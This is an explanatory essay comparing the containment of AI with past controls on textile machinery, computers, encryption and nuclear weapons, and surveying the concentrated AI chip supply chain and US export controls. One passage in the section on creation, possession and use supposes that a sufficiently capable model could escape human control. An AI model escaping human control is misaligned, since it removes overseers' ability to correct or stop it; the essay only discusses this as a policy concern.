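# Is AI easier or harder to contain than earlier general-purpose technologies?

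## What containment means and which parts of AI it could apply to

Containment is society's ability to limit who can build, hold or use a technology, and to slow or stop it. Steam power, electricity and computing all spread across the world economy, and artificial intelligence (AI) may well do the same. To build one of the most capable AI models, a developer needs a very large number of specialised chips, which few companies can make and few can afford. The finished model, however, is a file of numbers that can be copied like any other file. The need for chips could make AI seem easier to contain than electricity ever was, but the ease of copying the file could make the effort seem hopeless. The answer depends partly on which of these matters more.

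Whether AI is easier or harder to contain than earlier general-purpose technologies depends on what one wants to contain and for how long. Containment is also different from restraint, which is a decision, voluntary or imposed, not to develop, release or use a capability, or to delay doing so. A society may never use its ability to contain a technology, and one company's restraint does not contain a technology if all its competitors carry on.

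### The claim that such technologies always spread

Economists call inventions like the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies. The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who later compared electricity with information technology, restate the criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so keeps getting cheaper for its users, and makes further inventions easier.

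Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, thinks that nobody has ever really held such a technology back. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), write that almost every foundational technology obeys a "seemingly immutable law: it gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates". The mechanism is a loop. Demand pushes costs down, and lower costs bring in more demand. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, puts numbers on it. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 of them fifty years later. The carmaker Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the automobile, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion combustion engines. (In the essay Suleyman also drops the book's "almost" and says "every".)

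This record is limited as evidence about AI because spreading to most sectors is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. If a government had kept an invention in the hands of a few owners, economists would never have counted it as one. The book mentions a study that counts twenty-four general-purpose technologies in human history. They can show how technologies spread and how long it takes, but not that containment always fails. *AI's Wave* (2024), a review of the book by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that professional historians of technology would find its wave metaphor simplistic. Neither objection undermines the argument about the loop of demand and cost, which doesn't depend on this record. The loop is a reason to expect pressure towards spread, but it doesn't show how much pressure a determined society could withstand.

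### Suleyman's containment, and his four features

*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Suleyman 2025) defines containment as the "ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. This is close to the definition at the start of this page, but Suleyman also includes safety engineering, audits, new forms of company ownership and a change of culture among engineers. On this wider reading, a technology could be in every household and still count as contained if society kept it safe, as cars arguably do because of brakes, licences and speed limits. The narrower meaning, which concerns who can build, hold or use a technology, is the one relevant to whether AI will spread.

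Containment also has an older, geopolitical meaning, which comes from the American policy of containing the Soviet Union. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* points out that the export controls the United States placed on advanced chips in October 2022 are containment in this sense. They aim to keep a rival country from acquiring the technology, but they don't limit how much of it American companies can build.

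Why should AI be harder to contain than what came before? Suleyman and Bhaskar name four features, which they think AI shares with synthetic biology, the book's other subject:

- Asymmetric impact: one person or one program can have effects far out of proportion to the resources behind it.
- Hyper-evolution: the technology improves and branches out so quickly that rules written for one version soon face another.
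- Omni-use: the same system serves a great many purposes, so a ban on the dangerous ones tends to take useful ones with it. The authors prefer this word to "dual-use", the usual term for things with both civilian and military applications.
- Autonomy: the systems increasingly act without a person supervising each step.

Speed and breadth of use make AI's spread harder to prevent, because legislators can't keep up and more people want the technology. Asymmetric impact doesn't make spread more likely, but it makes a leak more dangerous. If one malicious holder could cause a catastrophe, limiting AI to a hundred holders isn't enough. Autonomy is mostly a problem of controlling the system itself, and it would be a problem even if only one company had such a system. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that all technology has asymmetric impact and breadth of use to some extent, and treat only autonomy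 as new.

Ease of copying isn't among the four, which is a little surprising, since it is the plainest difference between AI and a steam engine. But *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay Suleyman wrote with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, describes AI algorithms as "much easier and cheaper to copy and share (or steal) than physical assets".

Nuclear weapons, which only a few states have, are the obvious counterexample to the law of spread. Suleyman accepts them as "at best a very partial and uneasy exception", citing the thousands of warheads still deployed, the new states trying to build them, and a long run of accidents and near misses. New states' efforts to get the bomb are relevant to spread, but an accident with a warhead that its owner has held for decades is a safety problem, from which we learn little about whether the weapons can be kept from others.

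Suleyman and Bhaskar's book argues strongly that technology inevitably spreads, but its practical proposal is modest. They write that containment is not, on the face of it, possible, and also that it must be, and they offer ten steps towards it. The step that concerns hardware is to use choke points, places in the supply chain where a few suppliers control something everyone needs. Advanced chips are the main one, and the book also mentions large-scale cloud computing, which six companies dominate. Suleyman and Bhaskar think such controls can slow the wave "at least for some period of time and in some areas". The delay would allow time for safety measures, a tested off switch, legislation and alliances. In their own summary of the book, they describe the aim as buying time "for regulators and defensive technologies".

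### From chips to a released model

Developers train AI models on chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and they link many thousands of these chips in data centres. The calculation the chips perform is called compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

A language model starts as a very long list of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. During the training run, chips feed the model text, and it predicts what comes next. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error. The chips repeat this over an enormous body of text, which can take months at a leading developer. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

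When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file that is, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone with that file, suitable hardware and some fairly standard software can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, even if the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to produce it.

Running the finished model is called inference. A user sends a question, the chips pass it through the weights, and an answer comes out. This takes chips too, though far fewer for a single copy than training took. (A company with hundreds of millions of users still needs a great many, because it is running a great many copies at once.)

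The developer also has to decide whether and how to release the model. It can keep the model in-house. It can sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, which lets it turn a customer away or withdraw the model altogether. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. After that, it has little practical control over the downloaded copies.

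### Creation, possession and use

People could try to contain the creation of new AI capabilities, the possession of existing models, or the use of those models.

Creation means training a model that can do something no earlier model could. It requires chips, money and skilled researchers, so a government that can withhold any of these can limit it. Possession means having the weights of an existing model. Containing it depends on whether the developer has published the weights and, if not, how well it guards them. Use means getting a model to do things, which a paying customer can do without having the weights. A developer that sells access can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this to someone running a downloaded copy on their own computer. The only remaining control is ordinary law, which is mostly enforced after misuse has occurred.

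A developer can keep a model's weights private and still fail to contain its capabilities, because others can recreate them. OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and never published its weights. Three years later, according to Suleyman and Bremmer, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size, which anyone could download for free.

Which of the three a person most wants to contain depends a good deal on what they fear. In a 2023 interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Rob Wiblin asked Suleyman whether it was consistent to call for slowing AI down while his company at the time, Inflection AI, prepared to train models far larger than GPT-4. Suleyman answered that the main threat to the stability of states was "not the existence of these models themselves" but the proliferation of the power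 they confer. On that view, creating the models is tolerable as long as possession of them doesn't spread widely. A reader commenting on the interview objected that selling access already gives customers much of a model's power, even without the weights, which seems right as far as misuse goes. For anyone who worries that a sufficiently capable model could itself escape human control, containing possession comes too late, because even the first copy is dangerous. Suleyman thought that worry was some eight to twelve years off.

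### Measuring containment

A society can judge how well it has contained any of these by how many actors can obtain a capability, how long after the first actor they obtain it, and whether anyone can reverse the spread.

Counting how many people have AI requires specifying what they can do with it, since ten more companies able to train a leading model is a very different development from ten million more people able to run one. For some harms, the number hardly matters once it passes a low threshold. Suleyman and Bremmer argue that "a single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage", so governance is only as good as its weakest participant. A choke point can delay the spread of AI, but even a two-year delay is close to worthless unless defenders use it, for example to patch software. How easily the spread can be reversed doesn't always depend on how many people have access or how quickly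 they got it. A chatbot that a company hosts on its own machines may reach a large part of the world within months, and the company could still switch it off in an afternoon. Model weights that only a few dozen people have downloaded are much harder to get back.

Llama 1, a language model that Meta released in early 2023, shows how much the answers can differ for a single model. Meta meant the weights for researchers who applied for them, but someone leaked them onto the open internet within days. Containment of possession failed on every count. The pool of possible holders grew from an approved list to anyone with an internet connection, it grew faster than most governments could respond, and nobody could recall the copies.

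Use was a more mixed case. The most powerful models still needed sophisticated hardware, but midrange ones ran on computers that anybody could rent for a few dollars an hour, and Suleyman and Bremmer expected such models to run on phones soon. Hardware needs were therefore a practical barrier to using a leaked model, but a low and falling one.

The leak of Llama 1 hardly changed who could create advanced models. A person who had downloaded it could run and modify it, but could not train a much stronger successor without a large cluster of chips and a team that knew how to use it. A government that controlled the supply of chips had as much influence over that training as before the leak. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded a few months later that governments may manage to control the materials for building the most advanced models, yet "can do little to stop the proliferation of those models once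 they are trained". That is true of a model whose weights get out, but when the weights remain private, as GPT-3's did, proliferation is delayed until somebody else can train an equal model, and how long that takes depends a good deal on the supply of chips.

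## How earlier technologies were controlled, and for how long

Governments have tried to keep valuable technologies to themselves by guarding the machines, the people who understood them, or the necessary materials. Britain did this with textile machinery, the United States and its allies with powerful computers, the United States with encryption software, and the nuclear powers with the bomb. We know fairly well what these controls covered and how the technologies spread despite them. It is harder to tell how long the controls delayed anyone, because most technologies spread slowly even when nobody tries to stop them.

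### Artisans and textile machines

For more than a century, Britain made it a crime to take many of its best industrial techniques abroad. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), the historian David Jeremy counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799. Some banned skilled workers from emigrating and punished anyone who enticed them to go. Others banned the export of tools and machines, at first for a few trades and later for cotton, iron and steel. A notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, extended the penalties to parts, models and plans.

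Enforcement relied heavily on fines and rewards. A ship's captain who knowingly carried forbidden tools forfeited £100, according to another notice in The Gazette, and the officer who seized the tools kept half of what they fetched at auction. Oaths were less of an obstacle. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes a letter home from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. The customs officers there asked how he had got out of England without swearing falsely. Mearbeck answered with a line of satirical verse that blamed an oath on whoever imposes it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

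Smuggled machines were often useless without someone who knew how they worked. In 1783 a spinning mule, a machine for making fine yarn, arrived in Philadelphia. Joseph Hague failed to assemble it, although he had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a simpler, hand-powered machine, about eight years earlier. In Rhode Island, the merchants William Almy and Moses Brown bought several machines based on Richard Arkwright's water-powered frame. *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England* (Rosenbloom, 2002) reports that they had little success getting the machines to work.

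Samuel Slater had the knowledge that Almy and Brown lacked. He had learned how the machines worked in a Derbyshire mill, and he decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machinery. According to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*, he left England at 21 disguised as a farmer, because taking his knowledge abroad was illegal. In 1789 he joined the two merchants, and they began building the first water-powered spinning mill in the United States. Over roughly the next fifteen years, small mills spread across southern New England, many of them owned or run by Slater's relatives and associates. A ban on emigration has to stop nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge, because one person who gets out can train others.

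British engineers and manufacturers disagreed before parliamentary committees in 1824 and 1825 about how much a foreigner could learn without such a person. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers thought the French could copy the latest machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Cotton manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model wasn't enough, and that a copyist needed a full-size machine. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay, who had pioneered precision tools for cutting metal, overrated rivals who did not yet have them. The barrier later fell for at least some countries. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) finds that in the late nineteenth century, countries with technical knowledge written in their own language shifted towards industries that could use the new techniques, and other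 countries did not.

Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843. For those nineteen years, a machine-maker could legally move to France and build machines that British workshops could not freely export there. In an 1826 debate (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*), one member complained that skilled artisans were leaving daily to supply other countries with machines that England could have sold them. Jeremy concludes that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

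### How much of the delay came from the ban

Two copies of the British spinning jenny were running in Philadelphia within five years of its 1770 patent, but Arkwright's spinning frame, patented in 1769, took about twenty years to work well there. Large-scale use took much longer. As late as 1807 the United States had only 8,000 spindles, while Britain had millions.

Rosenbloom attributes that gap to competition rather than to the ban. Americans were well informed about British methods, but they were short of skilled labour and capital, and British yarn and cloth were hard to compete with. Then the Embargo Act of 1807 and the War of 1812 shut British goods out, and the American industry's use of raw cotton rose from 1,000 bales in 1805 to 90,000 in 1815, even though Britain's export ban was in force throughout. If lack of access to the technology had been the main obstacle, shutting out British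 goods should not have made so much difference.

France had a similar experience. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) estimates that France had 900 spinning jennies in 1790 and Britain had 18,000, although their cotton industries had been similar in mid-century. The French state had sent spies, subsidised machine-builders and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers. A mill-owner in Toulouse recruited twelve engineers from Britain, three of whom later moved to a firm in Aix. Yet when Napoleon's blockade of British goods began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. In a summary of the same research, Juhász reports that French spinning capacity quadrupled during the blockade and grew most in the northern regions that the blockade protected best from British competition.

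Juhász attributes France's slow start partly to the ban. The French had the blueprints and some British engineers, but limited access to the skills that workers learn by running machines every day. The ban probably made foreign mills more expensive and worse for a time, but it didn't keep the technology out, and nobody can say with much confidence how many years of delay it caused.

### Slow spread without controls

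Technologies that no government tried to contain also took decades to spread between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, including railways, electricity, telephones and personal computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the analysis to 31 technologies and estimated an average lag of 41 years.

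Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country started using a technology from the shape of its usage curve, not from a record of when the first machine arrived. Use of a new technology tends to climb steeply at first and then flatten, so if one country's curve is still steep when another's has levelled off, the first country probably started later. The method needs good data, and in the working version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) threw out nearly a third of their estimates as implausible, mostly because those estimates put adoption well before the invention existed.

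Cotton spinning is an especially useful case because a British export ban covered only part of the time the technology took to spread. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a blog post on research that followed up Comin and Hobijn's, gives an average adoption lag of 130 years for mechanised spindles, counted from 1779. Britain dropped its last controls on machinery exports in 1843, so spindles continued to spread slowly for about half of that lag without any British law restricting their export.

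Slow spread is therefore poor evidence of containment. A control has worked only if it lengthened the delay that poverty, missing skills and foreign competition would have caused anyway. That delay has also been shrinking, so a government that does nothing today can't count on the decades of delay it would have had in 1800. In the 2008 version, half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and this trend holds across the two centuries of data.

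Individual technologies differed widely from the averages, which is one reason historians object to picturing technology as a series of waves, an objection mentioned in the Issues in Science and Technology review of Suleyman's book. More than half of the variation in Comin and Hobijn's lags comes from differences between technologies. Even cotton machinery didn't spread as a single wave. American mills adopted Arkwright's frame, which children could operate, but made little use of the mule, which needed skilled adults. In Britain the mule was far more common than the frame. The same export ban covered both machines, so it can't explain why American mills adopted one so much more than the other.

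### Computers and the rising limit

From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc of goods on a joint list, kept by the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The list included powerful computers. Exporters needed a licence, which officials could refuse or grant with conditions. The Soviet Union got round the controls partly by smuggling and copying. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized American VAX computers that were being sent east by a roundabout route. Soviet engineers also built a family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and the first ones appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet computing remained well behind, though a planned economy with poor factories would probably have lagged without CoCom too.

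CoCom dissolved in 1994, and its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave no member a veto over another's sales. The United States continued to control computer exports by performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporting a machine above the limit required a licence or advance notice to the government, depending on the destination. Apart from countries under a near-total ban, the strictest rules applied to about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

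The limits didn't last. Under the first President Bush, a "supercomputer" was any machine above 195 MTOPS, a level that many desktop computers exceeded before the end of the decade. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994 and freed most exports below 2,000 in 1996. A law for the 1998 fiscal year then required exporters to give advance notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the fifty countries. That level rose to 6,500 in January 2000, to 12,500 in August, and to 28,000 about six months later, in February 2001. By law, each increase had to wait 180 days after the President reported it to Congress. The Federal Register (2000) explains the increase to 28,000 by saying that computers up to that level were so widely available that only a limit that high was "realistic and enforceable".

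In January 2002 the US government announced a control threshold of 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia. This was 95 times the notification level of four years earlier. Ordinary computers hadn't improved nearly that much since then, so some of the increase must have come from a change of mind about what was worth controlling. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticized the official justification for concentrating on whether such computers were available, and asked for a more thorough analysis.

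Clusters were a worse problem than faster processors. A buyer could link many machines, each below the limit, into one system well above it. GAO, in *Export Controls* (2000), called the controls ineffective for this reason, since they applied to individual machines. A higher number doesn't fix that, and the same difficulty awaits any rule that counts computing power one box at a time. The government eventually replaced the MTOPS measure, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) also removed the section of the export rules devoted to high-performance computers. (AI compute thresholds, which apply to a training run, escape the clustering problem but can still go out of date.)

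In 1998, the controls could still keep the better computers from some buyers, because few companies outside the United States made them. The decision to relax the controls in 1996 had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that controlling the weaker machines was becoming costly and ineffective. But *Export Controls*, GAO's 1998 testimony on that evidence, reported that China, India and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that the machines they built themselves were probably limited. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in those countries. The controls did much less once buyers could assemble the same computing power from ordinary parts.

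### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, American law treated most encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a State Department licence to export them. Mass-market software could get easy approval only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, which a determined attacker at the time could search, but the 128-bit keys sold inside the United States were far beyond anyone's computers.

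Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to decrypt a message from the weak version in about eight days.

Strong encryption was already abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and somebody put it on the internet, where it soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case, but they could not have recalled the program anyway. Researchers had also published the main methods, and one of PGP's ciphers came from Zurich, so the knowledge did not belong to the United States.

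The rules also allowed a book of source code to leave the country, but not the same code in electronic form. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this in 1997, when volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version of PGP and rebuilt the program from it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. That year the government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a review.

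Export controls on encryption probably delayed most people's use of strong encryption by several years, because most people use whatever comes with their browser. They hardly delayed anyone who wanted strong encryption and knew where to look. Companies also had a reason to build weak encryption into products sold everywhere, since it saved them from making two versions. In 2015, fifteen years after anyone had needed the old export-grade keys, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using them. The controls therefore affected the products that a few large companies sold, even when they had completely failed to contain the underlying software.

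### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

Nuclear weapons are the best example of control that lasted, though they are not a general-purpose technology. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, some eighty years after the first test.

Secrecy about the design explains only a small part of this. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the American project. In the mid-1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced a design that experts thought credible, though they had none of the material needed to build it.

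A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the much more common uranium-238, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, repeating the process many times. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and workers have to dissolve intensely radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding to extract it. Both routes require large, specialised plants and unusual equipment, which inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for.

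Fissile material is also easy to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the records and stocks of civilian nuclear plants for missing material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb.

Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which governments could control, but they still had to agree to do so. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, recounts that the first attempt, the Baruch Plan to put nuclear technology under international control, failed because the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. The later non-proliferation regime required less of the strongest states. A few kept their weapons, which gave them a reason to stop others from getting any, and security guarantees made it easier for other countries to go without.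 Countries such as Japan and West Germany could have built a bomb but chose not to. Their restraint, which a shortage of uranium doesn't explain, is part of why only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

Nuclear controls fail mostly on the civilian side. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and Trager notes that some critics think this help has led states to start weapons programmes they otherwise would not have. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from an enrichment project in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Better technology has been weakening even nuclear controls, because a centrifuge plant is smaller and uses much less electricity than the gaseous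 diffusion plants of the 1940s, which makes it easier to hide.

### Why some controls lasted longer

The table compares the four cases by the features that seem to have mattered most. Its last column is a rough judgement, because nobody can observe how fast a technology would have spread without the controls.

| Case | Scarce physical input | Visible facilities | Producers | How know-how travelled | Cost of copying | Civilian demand | Delay |
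|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British artisans and machinery, 1695–1843 | None | Mills, but beyond British reach once abroad | Many British workshops | With skilled workers, later also on paper | High at first, then falling | Very broad | 5 years to the first American jennies, about 20 to a working water-powered mill; the ban's share is unclear |
| Powerful computers, 1949–2006 | Fast processors, until ordinary ones could replace them | Large machines, then inconspicuous clusters | Few at the top, many below | Through trained engineers and publications | High for the best machines, falling every year | Broad and growing | Probably years for the best machines; some limits lasted only months |
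| Encryption software, 1990s | None | None | Anyone who could program | In papers, books and code | Almost nothing | Broad, especially for online business | Almost none for determined users, several years for ordinary products |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1945 | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Large plants, though centrifuges are easier to hide | A few states | Through scientists, spies and public papers | High, because every bomb needs new material | Power stations, but none for the bomb itself | 4 years for the Soviet Union, decades for most states |

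Broad civilian demand weakened the controls on machinery, computers and encryption, because companies such as British machine-makers and American software firms wanted to make the sales that the controls blocked. Few companies had a comparable interest in selling bombs. In all three civilian cases, the government itself ended or loosened the rules, under pressure from its own exporters and with evidence that foreigners were getting the goods anyway.

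Having few producers helped control a technology only while buyers had no substitute. American computer makers were in a strong position in 1998. A few years later they were still among the world's best, but their position had weakened because many customers no longer needed the best machines. Similarly, keeping skilled artisans in Britain helped until enough of them had left to train others, but did little after that.

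Control depended most on whether each new copy of a technology required more of a physical input. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, and a country that acquires enough for one warhead has to find more for the next. A spinning jenny worked for years, and a good mechanic could use it as the pattern for another. Chips, which people often compare with uranium, are like the jenny in that they can train one model after another, but owning them does not enable anyone to make more chips.

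## The concentrated supply chain for AI chips

Making an AI chip takes machines and parts from companies in several countries, and only one company in the world can supply what one of the steps requires. Neither spinning machines nor encryption software had a bottleneck like this, which is the main reason to think governments could contain AI for longer than they contained those technologies.

### From lithography to the data centre

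Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A chipmaker without them can use older deep ultraviolet machines and print each layer in several passes, but every extra pass slows production and adds chances for a defect.

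Fabrication means printing, etching and coating a wafer until it holds finished circuits. TSMC in Taiwan does this for nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

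The logic die, the part of the chip that calculates, would be idle much of the time if data reached it slowly. Manufacturers therefore stack memory dies on top of one another and place the stacks right beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging joins the memory and the logic on a base with very dense wiring. It also makes larger chips possible, because a single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres and a bigger chip has to combine several. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

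Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but manufactures none of them. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest. Most of the finished chips go to a few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

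| Step | Main suppliers or owners | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All of them |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC about 90 per cent of contract work at 10 nanometres and below (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all between them, with SK Hynix above half (2025) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, some specialist companies | TSMC does most of it for leading AI chips |
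| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | Nvidia over 60 per cent of computing power (early 2026) |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71 per cent of AI compute (end of 2025) |

The fabrication figure, from Sastry and colleagues, is old, but TSMC has gained no serious rival since. Chip design, however, is becoming less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped computing power equal to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. (The H100, a 2022 chip, is the usual unit for comparing others.) That is about a third of what Nvidia produces in an average quarter this year. But competition between designers does little to ease the supply bottleneck, because Google's chips need the same factories and the same kind of memory as Nvidia's.

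### Why compute is easier to control than the other inputs

Besides compute, an AI developer needs data, algorithms (the methods and code for training) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to control because of four properties:

- Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Someone working on a new algorithm needs no such building.
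- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Once a researcher has published a method or a dataset, anyone can copy it.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are. Nobody has a comparable unit for talent.
- Concentration: a few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain.

They rate compute high on all four. A trained model rates high only on concentration, because few developers can produce one. It rates low on detectability because a copy can run on so little hardware that no one would notice.

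Recent evidence suggests that the largest AI data centers can be detected. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. That is more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch AI finds these sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. It estimates that about four in five of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its July estimate for Colossus 2 was 1,246 megawatts, about 1.3 times its November figure.

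Epoch AI cautions that its list is not comprehensive. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they can use a significant amount of power. Even a single site just under that threshold can be large, since at Abilene's efficiency 100 megawatts would run the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. A government with access to sales records and electricity bills would find more of these sites than a research group would, at least on its own territory.

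AI chips are harder to quantify than one might expect. Inspectors can count them, but they also have to choose which measure of performance to use. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by processing speed but 3.2 per cent by how fast memory can feed data to the processor. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A limit on processing speed alone would have missed much of that growth, just as the limits in MTOPS missed what buyers could do with clusters.

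How easily someone can be denied access to AI chips depends on who has the chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once, but a government whose companies have already sold chips abroad must rely on the buyer or the buyer's government to restrict access.

The stock of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The shares in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add about 23 million in 2026.

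Growth on this scale makes the large owners' share a misleading measure of control. If five companies hold 71 per cent of 22 million H100-equivalents, others hold more than 6 million. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that enough untracked chips could defeat a restriction even if most chips remained easy to track.

Most of the big sites are in the United States, but that may change. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* counts fifteen of the twenty largest markets for hyperscale data centres there, though the count includes data centres that do no AI work. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America's share of the power in new proposals for giant data centres fell from 80 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in the first half of 2026. Many proposals never get built,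 so this is weak evidence about where chips will end up.

### American export controls since 2022

The United States has used this bottleneck mainly against China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department put export controls on advanced AI chips, and a year later it tightened them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within the limits. The department added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

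Since then policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also stopped H20 sales to China in April and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In 2026 it was licensing sales of the more powerful H200 to China, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster.

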